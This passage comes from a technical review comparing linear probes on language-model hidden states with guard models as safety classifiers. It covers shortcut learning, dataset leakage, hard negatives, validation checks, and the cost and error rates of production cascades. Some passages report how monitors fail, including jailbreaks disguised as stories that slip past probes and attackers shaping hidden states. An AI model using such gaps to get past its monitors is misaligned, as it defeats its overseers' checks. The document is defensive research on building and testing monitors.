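The Dolly column matters because if the threshold were only too high, recall and false alarms would both fall, but the probe would still flag more harmful texts than harmless ones. The smaller model's first probe flags twice as many HarmBench prompts as Dolly prompts. The larger model's probes flag HarmBench prompts no more often than Dolly prompts, so they don't detect harm in HarmBench at these thresholds.

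Grammatical form may be part of the explanation. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions of questions. AdvBench's requests are also instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss them. But grammatical form can't be the full explanation, since Dolly includes many questions and the probes flagged few of its prompts.

Three further studies investigated what the probes had learned. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the same data. These classifiers don't use hidden states. They compare how often each word or short sequence of words appears in harmful and harmless training texts, and combine these ratios to classify a new text. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so the test was easy enough to do well on using word frequencies alone. The probes may still have learned more than word frequencies,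 because a probe that recognised harm would have scored just as well.

The second study tested this more directly by using GPT-4o to rewrite harmful prompts so that the content became harmless but the phrasing stayed the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as safe. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the figure was between 8% and 37%.

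In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten prompts to also remove the typical phrasing, and the same Llama probe classified 96.0% of them as safe. The researchers also tested the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, and found false positive rates of 40% to 80%. They conclude that the probes had learned to detect a mixture of instructional phrasing and trigger words.

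Arranging the Llama results for AdvBench by content and phrasing shows what is missing:

| Share flagged | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | About 99% | Not tested |
| Harmless content | 79.4% | 4.0% |

The deciding test, which has not been run, is whether the probe still flags harmful requests after they are paraphrased. If it does, it is responding to some harm as well as to phrasing. Otherwise, it is responding to phrasing alone or classifying anything unfamiliar as safe. The HarmBench results make the last explanation plausible, and it would also explain some of the 96%.

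The 79.4% probably overstates the problem too. The test appears to include the harmless version of every prompt, even those whose harmful originals were in the training data. A probe trained to classify "How to make a bomb" as unsafe will tend to classify a near-copy the same way. Some of the rewritten texts may also be strange, because the instructions to GPT-4o called for similar-sounding substitutes and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

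Even so, a probe that flags requests for bread recipes is not useful as a safety classifier. Changing the probe didn't help much. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewritten prompts, and probes on early, middle and late layers all did badly on new datasets, as did probes on models without chat training.

When Wang and colleagues instructed three of the models to answer "Yes" if a prompt was harmful and "No" if it wasn't, the answers were correct for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The published results don't cover the rewritten prompts or XSTest, which would have been harder to classify. Still, the models evidently had information about harmfulness that the probes had not detected.

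A probe can read the model's hidden state after the model has been asked to classify the text. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to classify the user's message and placed the probe at the end of the instruction. On datasets left out of training, AUROC rose by up to about 4 points. But an instruction to sort messages into classes "A" and "B", with no explanation of the letters, worked about as well as one that named the classes "malicious" and "benign". The gain in AUROC therefore doesn't seem to depend on telling the model what to judge.

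### Whether broader training data is a cure

Wang and colleagues regard superficial learning as inherent to probing. Their experiments varied the model, the layer and the type of classifier, but they trained every probe on one narrow harmful set and one harmless set. Other researchers have varied the training data, with much more encouraging results.

The clearest contrast is between two classifiers on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe trained on BeaverTailsEval had a recall of 29% on HarmBench. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained theirs on WildGuardMix, a large and varied set, and report an F1 of 97.6, which means a recall of about 95% because HarmBench has no safe prompts. However, one of their baselines, a linear classifier on the model's embedding layer, reached an F1 of 93.1. If those vectors come from before the first layer, as the name implies, they carry no context, and the classifier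 had little information beyond vocabulary. Broad training data can therefore raise recall on HarmBench simply by covering more words.

A probe trained on many datasets may still learn to recognise the datasets instead of harmful content. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) and harmless prompts. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could predict a text's label by recognising which dataset it came from. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training and used only for testing. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

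Part of that gap may come from pooling the scores into one AUROC, because each left-out dataset has its own probe and the probes' scores may be on different scales. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by as much as 25 points. Fomin tried to close the gap by reweighting the texts, balancing the classes, using adversarial training (which in this field usually means penalising features that reveal a text's source) and removing the directions that identify a dataset. None of these worked. Removing those directions probably had little chance of working, because they partly overlap with the ones that carry the safety signal.

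Hard negatives, harmless texts chosen to resemble harmful ones, address the fault more directly. The best evidence comes from a related task, detecting prompt injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text lengths and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They then added matched harmless examples to the training data, such as the same conversation without the injection. In six models, false alarms on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27%, and those on harmless text formatted like an injection fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. The probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications not included in the training data, false alarms stayed low but detection became less reliable.

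For harmful requests, hard negatives seem to help mainly with the kind of negative used in training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, in which harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. On types of prompt held out from training, the probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench, whose harmless but alarming prompts are constructed differently, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, but at most 3% of Alpaca prompts.

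Tsatsos used only 450 training prompts, so training on thousands of hard negatives from many sources might give better results. However, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding more diverse training data improved guard models' performance on some unfamiliar test sets but had no effect or did slight harm on others.

### Reasoning traces and production traffic

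SIREN was trained on far more data than the probes in *False Sense of Security*. Jiao and colleagues trained it on 236,528 examples from seven datasets, covering both prompts and replies, and tested it on Think, the set of reasoning traces, without further training. Its F1 averaged 11.2 points higher than the 8B guard model's. On the smallest Llama model, SIREN still worked well, while Llama Guard 3 1B was no better than chance.

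Think is a reasonable test for two reasons. Its traces look unlike anything in the training data, and they all answer harmful prompts, so dangerous topics occur in safe traces as well as unsafe ones, and a detector of alarming words should struggle. But safe traces will often contain the language of refusal, which a detector could use instead, and Jiao and colleagues report no word-count baseline that would show how well a classifier could do with such cues alone. The 11.2 points also come from a comparison with a single guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, so they reflect that model's weakness on reasoning traces as well as SIREN's strength.

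Deploying a probe in a real product introduces further kinds of distribution shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included hard negatives, such as questions about how a well-known breach worked. None of the test sets matched the training distribution exactly. The table gives error rates for five of the probes.

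| Probe | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
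| Selected design | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 6.7% |

The long prompts surround a short request with computer code, and the harmless ones have a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. In an average over all tokens, a 100-token request therefore counts for only about 0.01% of the total. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the other tokens are so numerous that they still outweigh the request. The selected design computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so it could handle long prompts after training only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took about 22 times as much compute.

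This failure is unrelated to trigger words. The averaging probe may well have learned the right direction and then lost the signal through averaging, so poor results on new data don't necessarily mean that a probe learned a shortcut. The low false positive rates on security questions suggest that training with hard negatives can work in a narrow domain, although the main results don't isolate the effect of the hard negatives.

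The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. More generally, attackers can shape hidden states to mislead a probe.

### Five checks

A developer can run the following checks in order. If a check fails, the developer should fix the training data or the test before moving on.

1. **Compare the probe with a bag-of-words baseline.** This is a classifier that sees only which words a text contains, trained and tested on exactly the same texts as the probe. If it does as well, the test can't show that the probe reads anything more. It is worth trying stronger text-only classifiers too. In Tsatsos's experiment, short sequences of characters did better than words (0.73 against 0.68). *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the capabilities a query requires, included sentence embeddings among its baselines. On 220 deliberately misleading queries,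 the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. Length alone should also be among the baselines.

2. **Hold out whole datasets.** Each source should take a turn as the test set, and the report should give recall and false alarms together at a threshold fixed beforehand. Fomin adds a useful diagnostic for individual features. If wⱼ is a feature's weight in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, its retention is the lowest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all the datasets. A weight that drops from 0.8 to 0.2 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 0.25, so the feature depended heavily on that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential sparse autoencoder features turned out to be shortcuts of this kind.

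3. **Test counterfactual pairs.** The pairs should be new to the probe, and preferably built around different words from those in training. Paraphrases of both members fill in the missing case in the AdvBench table. Deleting suspicious words is a poorer test. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. A probe with no information left would score 0.5, so a figure that low means the ranking had reversed, and the deletions may have introduced a cue of their own.

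4. **Shuffle the labels.** The developer assigns labels at random, repeats the entire procedure and checks that held-out accuracy is close to 50%. All versions of a prompt should get the same random label, so that accuracy above 50% reveals a split that lets the probe recognise prompts from training. With 200 held-out texts, the best of 32 layers could also reach about 57% by luck. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) discusses a related worry, that a large probe may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer the model has already computed. Shuffling can't expose a trigger word, because it breaks the word's link with the label along with everything else.

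5. **Change the direction and observe the model's own judgement.** The researcher asks the model whether a request is harmful, adds or subtracts the probe's direction while the model processes the question, and sees whether the answer changes. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with "Certainly" and "No" had this form, but the researcher should also ask the opposite question, to rule out a mere push towards refusal. Random directions of the same length provide a control, since any large enough push can disturb an answer.

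Of these checks, only the intervention gives evidence about whether the model uses the information. Its results are easier to interpret when the model's answer changes, because an unchanged answer may mean that the model holds the same information along another direction. Tsatsos did not run an intervention, and the experiments in *False Sense of Security* also examine what a probe can read. An operator who needs only a filter can skip the intervention but still needs the comparison with plain text, because a word counter that performs equally well is easier to run and understand.

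## Comparing probes with guard models

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether probes or guard models classify text more accurately. Jiao and colleagues report that SIREN, their classifier built on hidden states from every layer, outperforms guard models built on the same language models. Guan, Chen and Pan found in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that text classifiers performed better than probes. Differences in training data probably explain much of the conflict.

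### How much SIREN's training data could explain

These are macro F1 scores for SIREN on Qwen3-4B and for Qwen3Guard-4B, which the Qwen team built from the same model.

| Benchmark | SIREN | Qwen3Guard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.9 | −1.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.2 | 78.3 | +12.9 |
| Aegis | 82.9 | 78.2 | +4.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 | +0.9 |
| WildGuard | 88.3 | 90.6 | −2.3 |
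| SafeRLHF | 93.2 | 89.2 | +4.0 |
| BeaverTails | 84.3 | 80.1 | +4.2 |
| Average | 86.7 | 83.4 | +3.3 |

SIREN was trained on labelled examples from all seven benchmarks, while Qwen3Guard was used as released. OpenAI Moderation accounts for 12.9 points of SIREN's 23-point total lead, and without it the average lead falls from 3.3 points to 1.7. SIREN's training data included most of the texts in that benchmark, enough to learn some of the exceptions in OpenAI's policy, such as the one for hate speech quoted in order to comment on it.

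Even a crude adjustment to each benchmark's standard can raise the average score by about as much as SIREN's whole 3.3-point lead. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the largest Qwen3Guard's scores on the first five sets in the table average 81.6 in loose mode, and 86.1 if the researcher picks the better mode for each set. If SafeRLHF and BeaverTails gained nothing, the average over all seven would rise by 3.2 points. These are ordinary F1 scores for a bigger model, so the close match with SIREN's lead is partly luck. Still, SIREN's training gave it far more information about each benchmark than a choice between two modes would. The choice of mode can't explain the gap on OpenAI Moderation, because loose mode already suits that set.

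SIREN's results on other models also suggest that much of its advantage came from its training data. Jiao and colleagues trained versions of it on the hidden states of four general-purpose models and two guard models, and all six averaged between 85.6 and 87.6. The guard models they tested scored between 70.7 and 83.4. The version trained on Qwen3Guard-4B scored 87.6, 4.2 points above that guard's written verdicts. Qwen3Guard's hidden states evidently contained the information needed to match the benchmarks' labels more closely, but the Qwen team had trained the model to apply a different policy.

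But training on the benchmarks is not enough to outscore Qwen3Guard. SIREN's single-layer probes were trained on the same data and still scored lower, so SIREN's final network must contribute something. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning a guard model on SIREN's training examples.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran SIREN and the 8B Qwen3Guard on the same seven benchmarks and got the opposite ranking. SIREN scored 72.3 and Qwen3Guard scored 84.4. These figures warrant caution because their score for Llama Guard 3 1B was 34.9, half of what Jiao and colleagues measured, so the two teams must have run some of the classifiers very differently.

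### A closer match

Guan and colleagues trained four probes and a text classifier on the same 20,000 exchanges from SafeRLHF, half of them safe. The probes read layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B, and the text classifier was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also tested the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream as released. The test replies came from Qwen2.5-32B itself, under two kinds of jailbreak, so neither the probes nor the fine-tuned classifier had trained on texts from that source. The comparison was uneven because the probes could draw on a much larger model, which should have favoured them.

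The rolling probe averages its scores within each window of 16 tokens and takes the highest average. For full replies, the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of safe replies.

| Classifier | AUROC, full replies | Recall, full | False positive rate, full | Recall, partial | Safe replies flagged, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% | 61.8% | 14.5% |
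| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% | 82.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 94.8% | 5.8% |

Both text classifiers rank full replies more accurately than any probe. The mean probe scores 0.982, which means it ranks a safe reply above a harmful one in 1.8% of pairs. The fine-tuned classifier scores 0.995 and does so in 0.5% of pairs. At the chosen thresholds, the mean probe flagged 19 of the 483 safe test replies and the fine-tuned classifier flagged one.

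Those false positive rates depend partly on luck, because Guan and colleagues set the thresholds using only 51 safe replies. One false alarm in 51 is already about 2%, so a 1% target requires a threshold above the highest-scoring safe reply. Even with perfectly comparable test replies, the false positive rate would average about 2% (1/52), and rates of 0.2% or 3.9% would not be surprising. The AUROCs don't depend on these thresholds, and they also favour the text classifiers.

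The ranking changes when the classifiers have to judge a reply as the model writes it. The fine-tuned classifier was trained only on complete replies and did worst on partial ones. Qwen3Guard caught about 12 more of the 346 harmful replies than the rolling probe, but it also flagged 10 of the 172 safe replies, while the probe flagged three. Qwen3Guard typically first flagged a reply 3% of the way through, compared with 14% for the probe. The thresholds were set using only 28 safe replies, so the two classifiers may be about equally good at separating harmful replies from safe ones and differ here only because of where their thresholds fell. A comparison at equal false positive rates would show whether the probe has a real advantage.

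Jiao and colleagues also tested the models on partial text and found SIREN caught more unsafe reasoning traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every point they checked. But they measured only recall on unsafe traces, so SIREN may have caught more because it flags more traces overall, including safe ones.

### What a probe saves

Guan and colleagues estimate that the rolling probe needs about 4.5 million arithmetic operations per exchange when it reuses the chatbot's hidden states. Qwen3Guard needs 3.4 trillion, about 750,000 times as many, and the fine-tuned 7B classifier needs 7.0 trillion.

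The probe's saving is smaller as a share of total computation, including the chatbot's. The 32B chatbot uses about 28 trillion operations on a 442-token exchange, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. Qwen3Guard would add about 12% to that, the fine-tuned classifier 25%, and the probe practically nothing.

The probes lose this advantage when a different model wrote the text. Guan and colleagues fed replies from two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B so that the probes could read them. This takes about eight times as much compute as running Qwen3Guard, and accuracy also fell. On replies from a 4B reasoning model, AUROC was 0.955 for the fine-tuned classifier, 0.887 for the rolling probe and 0.784 for the mean probe.

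Jiao and colleagues claim that guard models need about four times as much computation as SIREN, even when SIREN has to run its own language model. Their formula appears to count reading a 128-token text as the same amount of computation as generating a single token. If every token takes the same amount of computation, a guard that generates a four-token verdict needs about 2% more than SIREN, because it processes 131 tokens instead of 128. SIREN may still be faster, because a guard has to generate its tokens one after another. Sadhu and colleagues measured 8.4 milliseconds per text for SIREN and 32 to 45 milliseconds for guards with seven or eight billion parameters.

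### Reusing the chatbot's computation

An operator can also use a probe to decide which texts deserve a more expensive check. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested this idea at Anthropic on prompts that sought help with biological weapons. Their best simple probe scores each token and keeps a moving average,

EMAₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × EMAₜ₋₁,

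where sₜ is the score at token t. The highest average becomes the score for the prompt. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the chatbot. A probe on the plain average of the hidden states did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, which costs 0.6%.

The researchers also retrained a copy of the chatbot's last layer as a classifier and reused all the earlier layers. This performed as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the chatbot. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further.

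Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer to screen prompts for a full-sized classifier cut computation by more than a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy. Some combinations did slightly better than the full-sized classifier alone because the first stage removed some of its false alarms. However, none of the attackers in the test data had targeted these classifiers, and a harmful prompt that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

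### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach into a system for live traffic. Its probe has to judge a conversation after every token, but each training label covers the whole conversation. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening.

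The researchers changed the training in two ways. They average the probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe thinks the text is at that point. If z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, the weight is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

where the sum covers all positions s and the constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The total loss is Σ wₜ × lossₜ, where lossₜ is the usual −log P(correct label) at token t.

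Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a conversation are −4, −4 and 3, so the probe scores the opening as harmless and a later part as harmful. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the conversation is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe for correctly treating the opening as harmless, whereas the new weights barely penalise it for this. If the conversation is harmless, the new weights penalise the false alarm at the end about three times as heavily as equal weights do. The new weights therefore suit a system in which a single alarm stops the reply.

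Each change reduced successful attacks in tests, and the two together worked best. Using every layer also worked better than using fewer. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### The cost of a cascade

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

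If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges reaches the second, then

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the Haiku classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, or 1,000 units for 1,000 exchanges. Anthropic's earlier cascade first ran a small language model that used about a third as much compute, then passed 10% of exchanges to the classifier, for a total of 333 + 100 = 433 units. A probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% brings the total to about 55 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. This agrees with the saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Even if the earlier cascade had passed on no exchanges, its first stage would have used 333 units.

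A cascade can also lose recall at both stages. If the first stage sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. The first threshold should therefore be low, even though the second stage then has more false alarms to clear. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic's probe sent to the second stage ended in a refusal.

| Anthropic system | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
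|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The final system's saving in computation is much clearer than its improvement in refusal rate or robustness. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, but that is relative to the 0.38% published for the original system. Relative to the 0.073% in this table, the drop is about a third, and the earlier cascade refused less often than the final system. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but at the earlier cascade's rate they would have had a nearly even chance of finding one or none.

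Google DeepMind's cascade relies more on the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe alone classifies prompts it scores very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of attacks disguised as stories, half as many as the probe, but it missed 8.7% of known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the probe.

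### Choosing between them

The choice between a probe and a guard model depends first on access to hidden states. A company that runs its own chatbot can add a probe with almost no extra computation, while one that reaches a model through another company's service usually can't see the hidden states. The second company could run a probe on a separate open model, but that would require a full pass through that model, which takes about as much computation as running a guard model of similar size.

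The choice also depends on traffic. With a few thousand exchanges a day, an operator may be able to run a guard model on all of them, and the guard model can also identify the harm category. With millions, a probe followed by a guard model is more attractive. A probe that blocks texts by itself needs a very low false positive rate, and the polytope's extra refusals of helpful prompts show that false positives can outweigh a gain in speed. An operator who often updates the chatbot also has to recheck the probe each time, whereas a separate guard model stays the same.

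When the policy changes, the operator of a probe or a guard model has to label new examples and retrain, which takes much less compute for a probe. Moving the threshold may not be enough. *FlexGuard* (2026) tested guard models under strict and loose criteria, with a threshold fitted to each, and Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell by 19.2% under the loose criterion. Some of that fall may only reflect the smaller share of texts that a loose criterion counts as unsafe.

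A policy-conditioned classifier should not need retraining when the policy changes, but only if its verdict depends on the policy. Sadhu and colleagues tested one such classifier, Latent Policy Guard, on cases that broke a rule. When they replaced the rule with one that permitted the same conduct, only 7.1% of the classifier's "unsafe" verdicts changed, even though it usually cited the right clause.

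They also built sets of four cases from two rules and two situations. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits, so whether a $2,500 account qualifies depends on both the rule and the type of account. Probes and guard models did little better than chance on these sets. A general 8B model did no better when it had to answer in one token. When it could reason first, it got all four cases right in about three-quarters of the 40 sets tested. Reasoning models such as gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore handle a changing policy better, though they use more compute per text. An operator can test such a model before relying on it by reversing a few rules and counting how many verdicts also reverse.
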